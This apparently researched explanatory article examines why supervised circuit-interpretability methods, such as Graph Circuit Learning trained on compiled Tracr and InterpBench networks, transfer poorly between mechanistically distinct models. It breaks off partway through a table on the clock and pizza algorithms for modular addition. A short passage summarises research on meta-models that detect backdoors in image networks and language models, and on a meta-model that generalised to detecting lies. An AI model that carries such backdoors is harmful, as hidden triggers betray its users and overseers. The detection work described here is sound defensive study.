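# Why supervised circuit interpretability transfers poorly across mechanistically distinct models

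## What is a circuit, and what would it take for one to transfer?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of the computation inside it. Training produces that computation automatically, so developers can build a working network without understanding how it works. One common product of the research is a circuit, which is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on some task. Finding and explaining a circuit by hand is slow, so supervised circuit methods learn from networks whose circuits people have already labelled, and then find or describe circuits in unlabelled networks. But two networks can do the same task by different means, so labels made on one (the source model) may be wrong or meaningless on another (the target model).

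Transfer matters partly because people want to use circuits to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list among the field's goals in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A monitor trained on one model's labels works on another model only if the labels still fit. Direct measurements of this fit are scarce, because most tests of supervised methods have used target networks built the same way as the training examples. Much of the case for poor transfer is therefore an inference from how networks differ.

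### Components and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, called a logit, to every token that might come next. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer's components are attention heads, which move information from one position's residual stream to another's, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits.

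Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer passes to a later one goes through it. Two consequences of this design bear directly on transfer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and the layer's output is simply the sum of what they write. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so anyone can shuffle the heads within a layer, weights and all, and the model will behave exactly as before. The residual stream also has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out no particular set of directions in it. Rotate every matrix that writes to the stream, apply the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from it, and the outputs stay the same while the internal numbers all change. (This holds exactly only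 if one sets aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step, as Elhage and colleagues do.)

A circuit is a subgraph of a model, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies image classifiers and uses features as nodes, where a feature is a direction in a layer's activation space. Most work on language models uses coarser nodes, such as whole attention heads or MLP blocks. Sharkey and colleagues warn that these are not natural units, since a single head can do several unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of heads is a convenient but somewhat rough description.

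### Patching and faithfulness

In activation patching, researchers test whether a component matters by replacing its activation with the one it had on a different input and watching the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation overwritten by the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. A component that only detects that the text is in English will show no effect, because patching only traces differences between the two prompts and both are in English.

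The direction of the swap matters too. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose a later component C fires only if A and B both do. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one of them repairs nothing. If C needs only one of them, restoring either one helps, but corrupting just one does no harm because the other still activates C. A researcher who ran only one kind of test could therefore leave both A and B out of the circuit.

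Single patches suggest which components to include. To test the circuit as a whole, researchers corrupt everything outside it and measure how much of the task performance survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a score on the task, M is the full model, C is the circuit running with everything else corrupted, and ∅ is the model with every component corrupted. The score is usually a logit difference: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. With invented numbers, let the full model score 4.5, the fully corrupted model 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.7. Then f = (3.7 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80% of what the full model achieves above the corrupted baseline.

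Because f can exceed 1, it can't be read as the percentage of the mechanism explained. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, which happens when the parts left out were lowering the score. The value of f also depends on what "corrupted" means. Mueller and colleagues insert activations from a counterfactual prompt, whereas *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) inserts averages over a dataset, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing under both schemes. A high f shows that the circuit can perform the task, but not that the intact model relies on it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore pairs faithfulness with a score for the damage done by removing the circuit, since components elsewhere may compensate for the loss.

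### A labelled circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The paper studies how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

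A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to see which heads carry this out. They used path patching, a variant of patching that changes a head's effect along chosen connections only, and took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Corrupting the direct path to the output from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary", and when the researchers fed them a name directly, they copied it to the output more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them name movers, then repeated the search one step further back each time and ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

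| Class | Heads named in the search | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Push against the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate token heads | | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | | Pass information about a token to the position after it |
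| Induction heads | | Detect the repetition by another route, with help from the previous token heads |
| Backup name movers | | Take over if the name movers fail |

Supervised methods can learn from labels for a component's membership in a circuit, such as "Head 9.9 belongs to the circuit," or for its role, such as "Head 9.9 copies names."

The circuit alone reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. (Wang and colleagues compare the two scores directly, without subtracting a corrupted baseline, so this isn't quite the f above.) The account is incomplete even for the model it was developed on. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. They also tested whether removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model would degrade both alike. For most choices of heads it did, but for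 sets picked by a search for the worst case, the two scores differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference of 3.56. So even the most careful labels in the literature are only good approximations for one model on one family of sentences, and any attempt to transfer them starts with those limits.

If someone retrains GPT-2 small on the same text with a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, there is no reason to expect head 9.9 to be a name mover again. As Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a head's position within its layer is arbitrary in the standard transformer. The twelve heads of layer 9 can be arranged in 479,001,600 orders, all of which compute the same function and are equally likely to result from training. Even if the retrained model again has exactly two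 name movers in layer 9 and one in layer 10, the chance that they are at 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 is one in 792 (one in 66 for layer 9 times one in 12 for layer 10).

The layer number is less arbitrary than the head number, since layers run in a fixed order and early ones cannot use the outputs of later ones. Trott suggests other things two circuits might share: what their heads do, how deep in the network they sit, when in training they appear, which other heads they work with, and where they lie in weight space. A label such as "copies the name it attends to, and uses the output of heads that detect repetition" still applies however the heads are ordered. Unlike "9.9", though, it doesn't give a head's position, so somebody has to find the head that fits it in the new model.

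### Three things that might transfer

People who say a circuit transfers may be referring to any of three things. One is the list of components, such as attention heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Another is the description of the algorithm, such as "find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other". The third is a predictor or monitor trained on labels, such as a classifier that identifies likely name movers in a new model, or one that detects a particular computation from a model's activations. Evidence that one of these transfers is not evidence that the others do, because each requires a different kind of similarity between the models.

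*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) distinguishes four levels at which networks can be the same, along the lines of David Marr's levels of analysis in neuroscience. At the functional level, the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. At the algorithmic level, they compute those outputs by the same steps. At the representational level, their activations contain the same information. At the level of implementation, individual parts do the same specialised jobs. The paper adds that similarity at each level is usually a matter of degree.

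The indirect-object circuit shows how two models can match at one level of description and differ at another. The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where that name first appeared in the sentence. GPT-2 small relies more on the position signal, but a different model could rely entirely on the identity of the name. The three-step description would be true of both models, but a monitor trained to read the position signal would not work on the second model because the signal would be absent.

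A list of components transfers only if the two models match at the level of individual parts and there is a way to map the parts of one to those of the other. The description of the algorithm is the easiest to transfer because the models need to match only at the algorithmic level, but it remains a hypothesis about the target model until someone locates the steps there and tests them by patching. The requirements for a predictor or monitor depend on its input. If it reads activations, the target must represent the same information, and in the same coordinates unless someone first works out a translation. If it evaluates heads by their weights or attention patterns, the models must match at the level of individual parts, because a name mover in the target has to look like a name mover in the source.

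Sameness at the functional level is not enough for any of the three, but it is the only level anyone can check by comparing outputs alone.

### Different coordinates and different computations

Two models are mechanistically distinct only if they do the same task by computations that still differ after we reorder the components and change the coordinates. Shuffling a model's attention heads and rotating its residual stream, for example, changes its weights and activations but not its computation.

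In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict a sequence that moves at random between four states. The trained weights had almost nothing in common. In each network, a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional hidden state was enough to do the task, and these subspaces were nearly at right angles to each other across networks. But after a linear change of coordinates, the activations in them correlated at about 0.99. On this evidence, the three networks are not mechanistically distinct. The angles still suggest that a monitor that reads fixed directions in one network would pick up almost nothing in the others, though Schiffman did not test this. So if a label fails to transfer between two models, that does not by itself show that they compute differently.

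Two models can perform the same task with genuinely different computations. To decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, a model can sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, or it can look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hard-coded four sorting procedures and two counting procedures as transformers and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. They scored pairs of models between 0 and 1. The score is high if one model's internal representations resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants, with resemblance measured up to a linear transformation. The different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting procedures, so the score correctly separated sorting from counting.

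Sun and Toneva also applied the score to indirect object identification. Earlier circuit studies had concluded that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit for the task and that the Pythia models use a different one. The scores were consistent with this, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the pairs from different families scored higher than the rest, and Sun and Toneva could not determine why. They measured a difference between models but did not apply GPT-2's labels to Pythia and count the errors, so it remains an inference that the labels would fail there.

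Schiffman, however, found similarities between models on the same task. In six models (three sizes of GPT-2, plus Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5), the computation ran through small subspaces at two sites, and a linear map linking the two sites transferred between model families. This doesn't contradict Sun and Toneva, partly because Schiffman did not include Pythia, and partly because the finding concerns the information in a subspace, which models can share even if different heads put it there.

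### Why researchers hoped for universality

The universality hypothesis is the idea that circuits recur across networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. In the weak form, models follow common principles or draw on a shared family of solutions, but the particular features and circuits in any one model are somewhat arbitrary. The paper's experiments on networks trained to do arithmetic in finite groups favoured the weak form.

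If strong universality were true, every head in the source model would have a counterpart in the target, and supervised circuit methods would only have to find it. Under weak universality, two models can implement different solutions from the same family and so be mechanistically distinct. A description of the family then transfers between them, but a list of one model's parts does not. A trained predictor would transfer better than the list but less well than the description, and would presumably do better the more of the family its training examples covered.

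In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the idea that similar features and circuits form in different neural networks, as one of three claims they called speculative. They had found curve detectors, units that respond to curved lines at a particular angle, in four image classifiers, and they called this evidence anecdotal. Universality appealed to them partly because they were proposing to spend thousands of hours tracing the neurons and connections of a network, and that work is far more useful if the results hold for other networks too. At best, they wrote, researchers might be able to look features up in a "periodic table of visual features". If the claim turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few models of special importance to society and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

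If a small model and a large one share a mechanism, researchers could also study the small one and apply the findings to the large one. Sun and Toneva's scores suggest that this would work within the Pythia family, where the 160-million-parameter model matches a 2.8-billion-parameter one on indirect objects.

Chughtai et al. and Gurnee et al. both recommend that, if universality fails, researchers spend less effort on dissecting individual networks by hand and more on automated methods that can be applied directly to the model of interest. Supervised circuit methods only partly fit this advice. They are automated, but their training labels come from other networks, so they still depend on some degree of universality.

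## How do supervised methods learn from labelled circuits, and how have they been tested?

A supervised circuit method needs many example networks with correct circuit labels. Analysis by hand can't supply them in bulk. Wang and colleagues needed a whole paper to label one circuit for one task in GPT-2 small. Researchers therefore write down an algorithm, build a transformer that carries it out, and take the labels from the construction.

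### Labels from compiled programs

Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) in 2021 as a programming language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. Its "select" operation compares every pair of positions in a sequence and marks those that meet a condition, much as attention does. For each position, "selector width" counts the marked positions and "aggregate" averages a value over them. "Map" applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does. To count how often each letter of a string occurs, a program selects the pairs of positions that hold the same letter and then takes the selector width. For "aba", the result is 2, 1, 2.

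Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that computes the same function. As Baker (2023) explains in *Inverse Tracr*, each comparison becomes one attention head, and counting or averaging also requires an MLP after the head. The compiler places every operation, so the program determines which components and connections belong to the circuit.

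Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones, though. Most of their weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH*. They also lack superposition (packing many features into fewer dimensions), which researchers think is common in trained networks. A predictor could score well on compiled networks just by learning that non-zero weights belong to the circuit. That rule would be useless on a language model, where nearly all weights are non-zero.

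### Training a network to follow a known circuit

To get labels on more realistic networks, Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr networks and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The original network serves as a template, and a larger transformer learns to copy its internal workings as well as its outputs. Each MLP in the template corresponds to the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each attention head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The new network has up to four heads per layer, while Tracr usually produces one or two, so some heads have no counterpart and are outside the circuit.

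The training objective has three parts. The first rewards correct answers. The second, which Geiger and colleagues had already used under the name interchange intervention training, replaces the activations of a component in the template and its counterpart in the new network with their activations from a second input, and rewards the new network if the two outputs match. Gupta and colleagues added the third, which penalises the new network if overwriting a component outside the circuit changes its answer. This addition makes the method "strict", hence the name SIIT.

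Without the penalty, a network can behave correctly when its circuit is patched even though some components are mislabelled. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the only component in the circuit outputs exactly that. Two others output x and −x, which cancel, so the answers are right and patching the circuit component always has the right effect. But patching just one of the other two changes the answer, so both are wrongly labelled as outside the circuit. Strict training rules this out. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed both kinds of patching test on every validation example.

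The same objective also discourages backups, like the heads that take over when GPT-2 small's name movers fail. A network trained with SIIT would incur a penalty for having them, because overwriting a circuit component has to change the output just as it does in the template. Unless the source program has a backup of its own, then, a predictor trained on these networks gets no examples of one. (This is an inference from the objective, not a measured result.)

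Gupta and colleagues compared a compiled network, a SIIT network and an ordinarily trained one on the same task. The SIIT network's weight distribution was much closer to the ordinary network's than the compiled network's was. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, they also disabled the parts that a circuit-finding algorithm rejected at various thresholds. The accuracy of the SIIT networks tracked that of the ordinary networks more closely than the accuracy of the compiled ones did. These results are good evidence that SIIT networks have realistic weights, but weaker evidence that their mechanisms are realistic. SIIT rewards a network for reaching the right answers in one particular way, whereas ordinary training rewards only the answers, so an ordinarily trained network might have learned a different way.

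Circuit labels for a trained language model can't be derived from how it was built. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, partly because several circuits can fit the same network. Researchers have found circuits by patching, such as the one for indirect objects, but these are hypotheses with known gaps. A predictor trained on them would learn to reproduce the gaps, and testing it against the same circuits would score those errors as correct.

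### Graph Circuit Learning, step by step

In Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), the supervised method that Tan and colleagues propose, each example is a pair of a model and a task.

The first step is to represent the model as a graph of its components, with an edge wherever one component's output could reach another's input, even many layers later. An attention head reads the residual stream separately for its queries, keys and values, and each of these inputs gets its own edge.

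The second step attaches data to the edges. Tan and colleagues run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one. In both runs, they record two vectors for every edge: the source component's activation and the "message" that arrives at the target, which is the activation multiplied by the source's output weights and the target's input weights. A backward pass through the clean run then gives a gradient, which measures how much the task loss would change if the target's input changed slightly. They also translate this gradient back to the source's side, which brings the total to six vectors per edge.

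Suppose, with invented numbers, that the message is (2, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and that the gradient at the target is (−0.5, 1). Patching the edge changes the message by (−2, 1), so the loss should rise by roughly (−2)(−0.5) + (1)(1) = 2. An edge with a change near zero probably doesn't matter. Existing methods such as edge attribution patching (EAP) use this dot product as the edge's score. GCL instead takes the raw vectors as input and learns from the labels how to use them.

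The third step is the graph neural network. Models differ in width, so a small attention module first converts each vector to a fixed length. The best version of GCL then redraws the graph so that every edge becomes a node, and links two of these nodes if one edge feeds into the other. Information passes along the links in both directions for several rounds. Tan and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this design. If two edges enter the same component, patching both can have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, and scoring each edge alone can miss that difference.

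Finally, GCL pools the results over token positions and prompt pairs and outputs one score per edge that estimates whether the edge is in the circuit. The training loss gives circuit edges extra weight wherever they are the minority.

### The test and its results

InterpBench was too small and repetitive for this purpose, so Tan and colleagues tried to expand it by applying SIIT to 30 more RASP programs. They kept 8. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs. Adding the 8 to 84 existing cases made 92. They then discarded 51 cases, nearly all because the circuit duplicated that of a case already in the set. That left 25 cases for training and 16 for the final test.

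Tan and colleagues kept related cases on the same side of the train-test split, so that near-copies of training cases would not appear in the test set. They counted two cases as related if their programs were the same apart from names and constants, had the same control structure, or provably behaved identically, or if their circuits were equal or had the same shape with the same component roles. By this standard, the 16 test cases are all unrelated to each other, but the 25 training cases form only seven groups, so the predictor learned from about seven kinds of example.

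The test set did include larger graphs than the training set. The largest graph has 262 edges in the training set and 1,520 in the test set, and the largest circuit has 27 edges in the training set and 66 in the test set. GCL still reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on the test cases, with the middle half of cases between 0.841 and 0.980. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Tan and colleagues approximate it from ten cut-offs. Without the links between edges, the median fell to 0.926.

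GCL looks much less accurate on a different measure. When Tan and colleagues allowed it to return no more edges than the true circuit contains, its median precision was 0.534 and its median recall was 0.462. Typically, nearly half of the edges it returned were wrong, and it missed more than half of the true edges.

These figures are compatible because circuits are sparse. The median circuit in the test set contains 5.7% of the edges in its graph. At that share, a graph of the median size, 262 edges, would have 15 edges in the circuit and 247 outside it. Pairing each circuit edge with each outside edge gives 15 × 247 = 3,705 pairs. An AUROC of 0.946 means that the outside edge ranks higher in 5.4% of these pairs, or about 200.

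Suppose the predictor returns its 13 highest-scoring edges and 7 of them are right. Precision is 7/13 = 0.54 and recall is 7/15 = 0.47, close to the reported medians. If each of the 7 correct edges has on average 3 wrong edges ranked above it, they account for 21 of the 200 misordered pairs. The other 179 involve the 8 circuit edges missing from the list, each of which has about 22 wrong edges above it. That puts a typical missing edge around 34th place out of 262. The overall ranking is good because almost every circuit edge is near the top, but so many edges lie outside the circuit that even a small share of them can fill half of a short list.

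GCL is roughly nine times more precise than random guessing, which would have a precision of about 0.057. It works fairly well for drawing up a shortlist for a human to check. When 10% of all edges are kept, it finds a median of 89% of the circuit, although about 70% of the kept edges are not in the circuit. It cannot replace analysis of the circuit, even on networks built by the same procedure as its training examples.

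### Comparison with methods fitted to one model at a time

Tan and colleagues ran six other methods on the same 16 cases. None of these methods learns from labelled circuits in other models, although they used the training cases to choose settings. In the table, precision and recall are medians under the same size limit. The last column is the mean area under the faithfulness curve, which shows how much of the model's behaviour remains as the method keeps more edges.

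| Method | How it finds edges | Precision | Recall | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCL | Predictor trained on other models' labels | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.820 |
| ACDC | Removes edges one by one and checks the effect | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.956 |
| EAP | Estimates each edge's effect from gradients | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.831 |
| EAP-IG | As EAP, with gradients averaged over several points | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.945 |
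| Subnetwork probing, edges | Optimises a mask over edges | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | Optimises a mask over components | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.861 |
| PGExplainer, adapted | Trains a small network to mask this model's edges | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.894 |

GCL ranks third of the seven methods on AUROC, behind EAP-IG and the adapted PGExplainer, when the score is computed from the ten cut-offs. When Tan and colleagues used every available cut-off instead, ACDC (0.979), EAP-IG (0.975) and EAP (0.960) all scored higher than GCL (0.945).

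The usual reason to train a predictor once is to save work on each new model. GCL does avoid ACDC's long sequence of tests, but EAP needs only the same kind of forward and backward passes as GCL, and Tan and colleagues do not claim that GCL takes less computation than EAP. Even in the conditions that suit supervised learning best, labels from other models have not yet produced better circuits than EAP, a simple gradient formula that uses no labels. Tan and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and aimed to show that the approach is feasible. With seven groups of training examples, there is obvious room for improvement.

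### Earlier work: decompilers and backdoor detectors

Some predecessors of GCL read a network's weights and output more than a score per edge. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the whole RASP program. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each with Tracr, and adapted the design of a speech-to-text system to translate the weight matrices into code. On 1,000 new programs, the model reproduced about 30% exactly, and over 70% of the programs it produced gave the same outputs as the originals for the same inputs.

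Those two figures come from different set-ups. The 30% applies when the decompiler receives the correct beginning of the program before it predicts each next piece. When it builds on its own output, as it would in real use, 26% of programs are exact and 73% are functionally equivalent. The gap between 26% and 73% matters for circuits because a decompiler can output a program with the right behaviour but the wrong steps, which would describe the mechanism poorly. Different programs often behave alike. In a sample of 10,000 of the generated programs, about 60% behaved identically to at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5% were textual duplicates.

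Thurnherr and Riesen warn that Tracr's sparse weights are very different from the dense weights that ordinary training produces. Baker had already tried to measure how much harder the task gets as the networks become more natural. He trained three separate decompilers, one for each of three kinds of network:

| Networks to decompile | Program tokens correct | Programs at least 90% correct | Programs fully correct |
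|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Tracr output | 73.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Tracr networks with a compressed residual stream | 66.4% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Networks trained from scratch to imitate Tracr networks block by block | 60.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

(The low scores for whole programs are partly due to the method. Baker's decompilers predicted every line at once, so one missing line could put all later lines out of place.)

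The cause of the decline is uncertain. Networks of the more natural kinds take minutes each to train, and Baker had only 71,000 of the most natural ones. The decompilers for the compressed and imitation networks both overfitted badly. More importantly, Baker tested each decompiler on the kind of network it had learned from, and nobody applied the one trained on Tracr output to the other kinds, so the experiment did not test transfer. The results suggest that natural-looking weights are harder to read even when the decompiler is trained on the same kind of network, but they do not show how much accuracy is lost when it is trained on a different kind.

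In a related project, *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the weights of about 4,000 image-recognition networks, some of which contained a backdoor. A backdoor is a trigger pattern that makes the network give an answer the attacker chose. Each label applied to a whole network, not to a circuit. The classifier was over 99% accurate on triggers from the training distribution, but had only "some success" when deliberately tested on other kinds of trigger. All the networks were trained on the same dataset, so changing the trigger alone was enough to weaken the classifier.

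Later work turned to language models, with mixed results. *Meta-Models* (2024) describes a model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about its behaviour. Trained on tasks such as detecting emotions and languages, it generalised well to detecting lies. It also worked with models from different families, though this does not necessarily mean that a meta-model trained on one family works unchanged on another. Backdoors have proved harder. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, finds that some techniques can flag a poisoned language model but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

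### What counts as an unseen model

The GCL test never puts related programs on both sides of the train-test split, so the predictor can't succeed by memorising circuits. The test networks have new programs, new circuits and in some cases larger graphs, but they have the same compiler, training objective and architecture (without layer normalisation) as the training networks, and each performs a single task. InterpBench also contains two indirect-object cases that were not compiled from RASP, but Tan and colleagues used neither.

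A trained predictor learns how features go with labels in its training examples, but it cannot distinguish the associations that hold for transformers in general from those that don't. Tracr always implements a given RASP operation the same way, and SIIT always makes components outside the circuit inert on the task. A predictor can use both regularities without losing accuracy on held-out cases, since they hold there too. Neither is guaranteed in a language model. GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit includes negative and backup name movers, and seven groups of compiled programs probably contain few examples of either.

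The labels cover an even narrower range than RASP programs do, because a program becomes a training example only if SIIT succeeds on it. SIIT failed on 21 of 30 candidates, so the labels come disproportionately from algorithms that are easy to train this way.

Some of what GCL learns should carry over. The product of gradient and message change estimates the effect of patching in any transformer, so a predictor that relied mainly on this product would probably do reasonably well on a language model. But EAP already computes it without labels. Labels can add knowledge of what circuits tend to look like beyond the estimated effect of each edge, but this knowledge is the most likely to depend on how the training networks were made, and so the least likely to transfer to a different model.

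There are signs of fragility even within the benchmark. One of the 46 versions of GCL that Tan and colleagues tried scored 0.931 in cross-validation, close to the winner's 0.942, and then only 0.816 on the test cases. They did not test any version on a conventionally trained network and explicitly limit their conclusions to the semi-synthetic setting. Poor performance on language models is therefore a prediction from the range of the labels, not a finding. (Other researchers have tried learning a map from one language model's circuit to another's, which is a different approach from training on compiled programs.)

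### Which trained networks resemble compiled programs?

Labels from compiled programs may also apply to ordinarily trained transformers if ordinary training tends to produce RASP-like programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) examined whether it does in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers in the normal way on algorithmic tasks such as sorting and copying, and on simple formal languages such as strings of balanced brackets. They then tried to extract a program from each network separately, without using labelled circuits.

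The first step rewrites the transformer exactly as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP designed for this, with a separate variable for each route that information can take through the network. This works only if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation without changing the network's behaviour much. The resulting program is enormous, so the second step prunes every line that makes no causal difference and, where possible, replaces learned matrices with simple operations such as "same token" or "previous position". A four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which pruning cut to 3. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program's predictions match the network's at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs.

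Success depended mostly on whether the network had learned a general solution. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network still worked at the longer lengths, and the method decompiled these networks but not the others. On the formal languages, it decompiled 9 of the 14 networks that generalised and none of the 3 that did not. Some of the extracted programs are familiar. For example, the program for copying a string without repeated tokens finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it, as an induction head does.

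Six networks were nearly perfect at the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. Huang and colleagues looked for programs that matched these networks at the training lengths alone, and found them for only three of the six. So a network can solve a task almost perfectly within its training range even when this method can't find a short program that matches it. A label from a compiled program for the same task may not correspond to anything in such a network.

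However, a failed decompilation doesn't prove that a network implements no program. Five formal-language networks generalised to longer strings, yet decompilation failed because their computation relied on layer normalisation. This could make transfer harder, since the InterpBench networks that GCL trains on lack the layer normalisation used in language models.

Even when decompilation succeeds, networks trained on the same task often share a program but not a circuit. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different seeds to find the most frequent letter. All ten decompiled to the same program, but pruning left seven different graphs of components. The pruning procedure may account for some of this variety. On other tasks, the programs also differed. To copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring letters repeats, one network stored combinations of three letters and processed them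 at each position. Another used only attention-like operations, so a predictor would need examples of both methods.

Huang and colleagues make no claim about language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, but that it could plausibly contain small programs for particular algorithmic tasks. Induction heads, which occur in language models, are the best evidence for that so far.

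## Do networks trained on the same arithmetic learn the same algorithm?

Huang and colleagues had to extract each network's program from scratch. For modular addition, researchers can instead write the candidate algorithms as formulas and check them against a network's weights and outputs. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. With modulus 12, as on a clock, 8 + 6 = 2.

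In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on this task with modulus 59. Each network receives two numbers, a and b, turns each into a vector (its embedding) and outputs a logit for each of the 59 possible answers c. The networks trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible inputs. Among those that got every remaining pair right, the researchers found two main algorithms: the "clock", which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, and a new one they named the "pizza".

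### The clock and the pizza

Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The embedding of a number t contains the point (cos wt, sin wt), where w = 360° × k/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. With modulus 12 and k = 1, w is 30°, so 1 is at 30°, 2 is at 60° and so on.

In the clock, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points and combines the products:

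cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a+b))

sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = sin(w(a+b))

The result is a new point on the circle at the angle w(a+b), so multiplying the coordinates has added the angles. The network then takes the dot product of this point with the point for each candidate answer c:

clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The hard step is the multiplication, which the network can do with its attention layer.

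In the pizza, the network only averages the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from the centre, and its angle is half of the one the network needs. If cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative, the midpoint lands on the opposite side of the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to a line through the centre, or to a pair of opposite pizza slices. Doubling the angle fixes both problems, because two directions that are 180° apart coincide after doubling. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and an MLP with ReLU units (which turn negative numbers into zero) computes absolute values easily. The logit is then

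pizza logit = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Here are four pairs that all sum to 2 with modulus 12 and w = 30°. "Strength" is the logit of the right answer.

| Pair | Angles of the two numbers | Midpoint | Clock strength | Pizza strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | At 30° | 1 | 1 |
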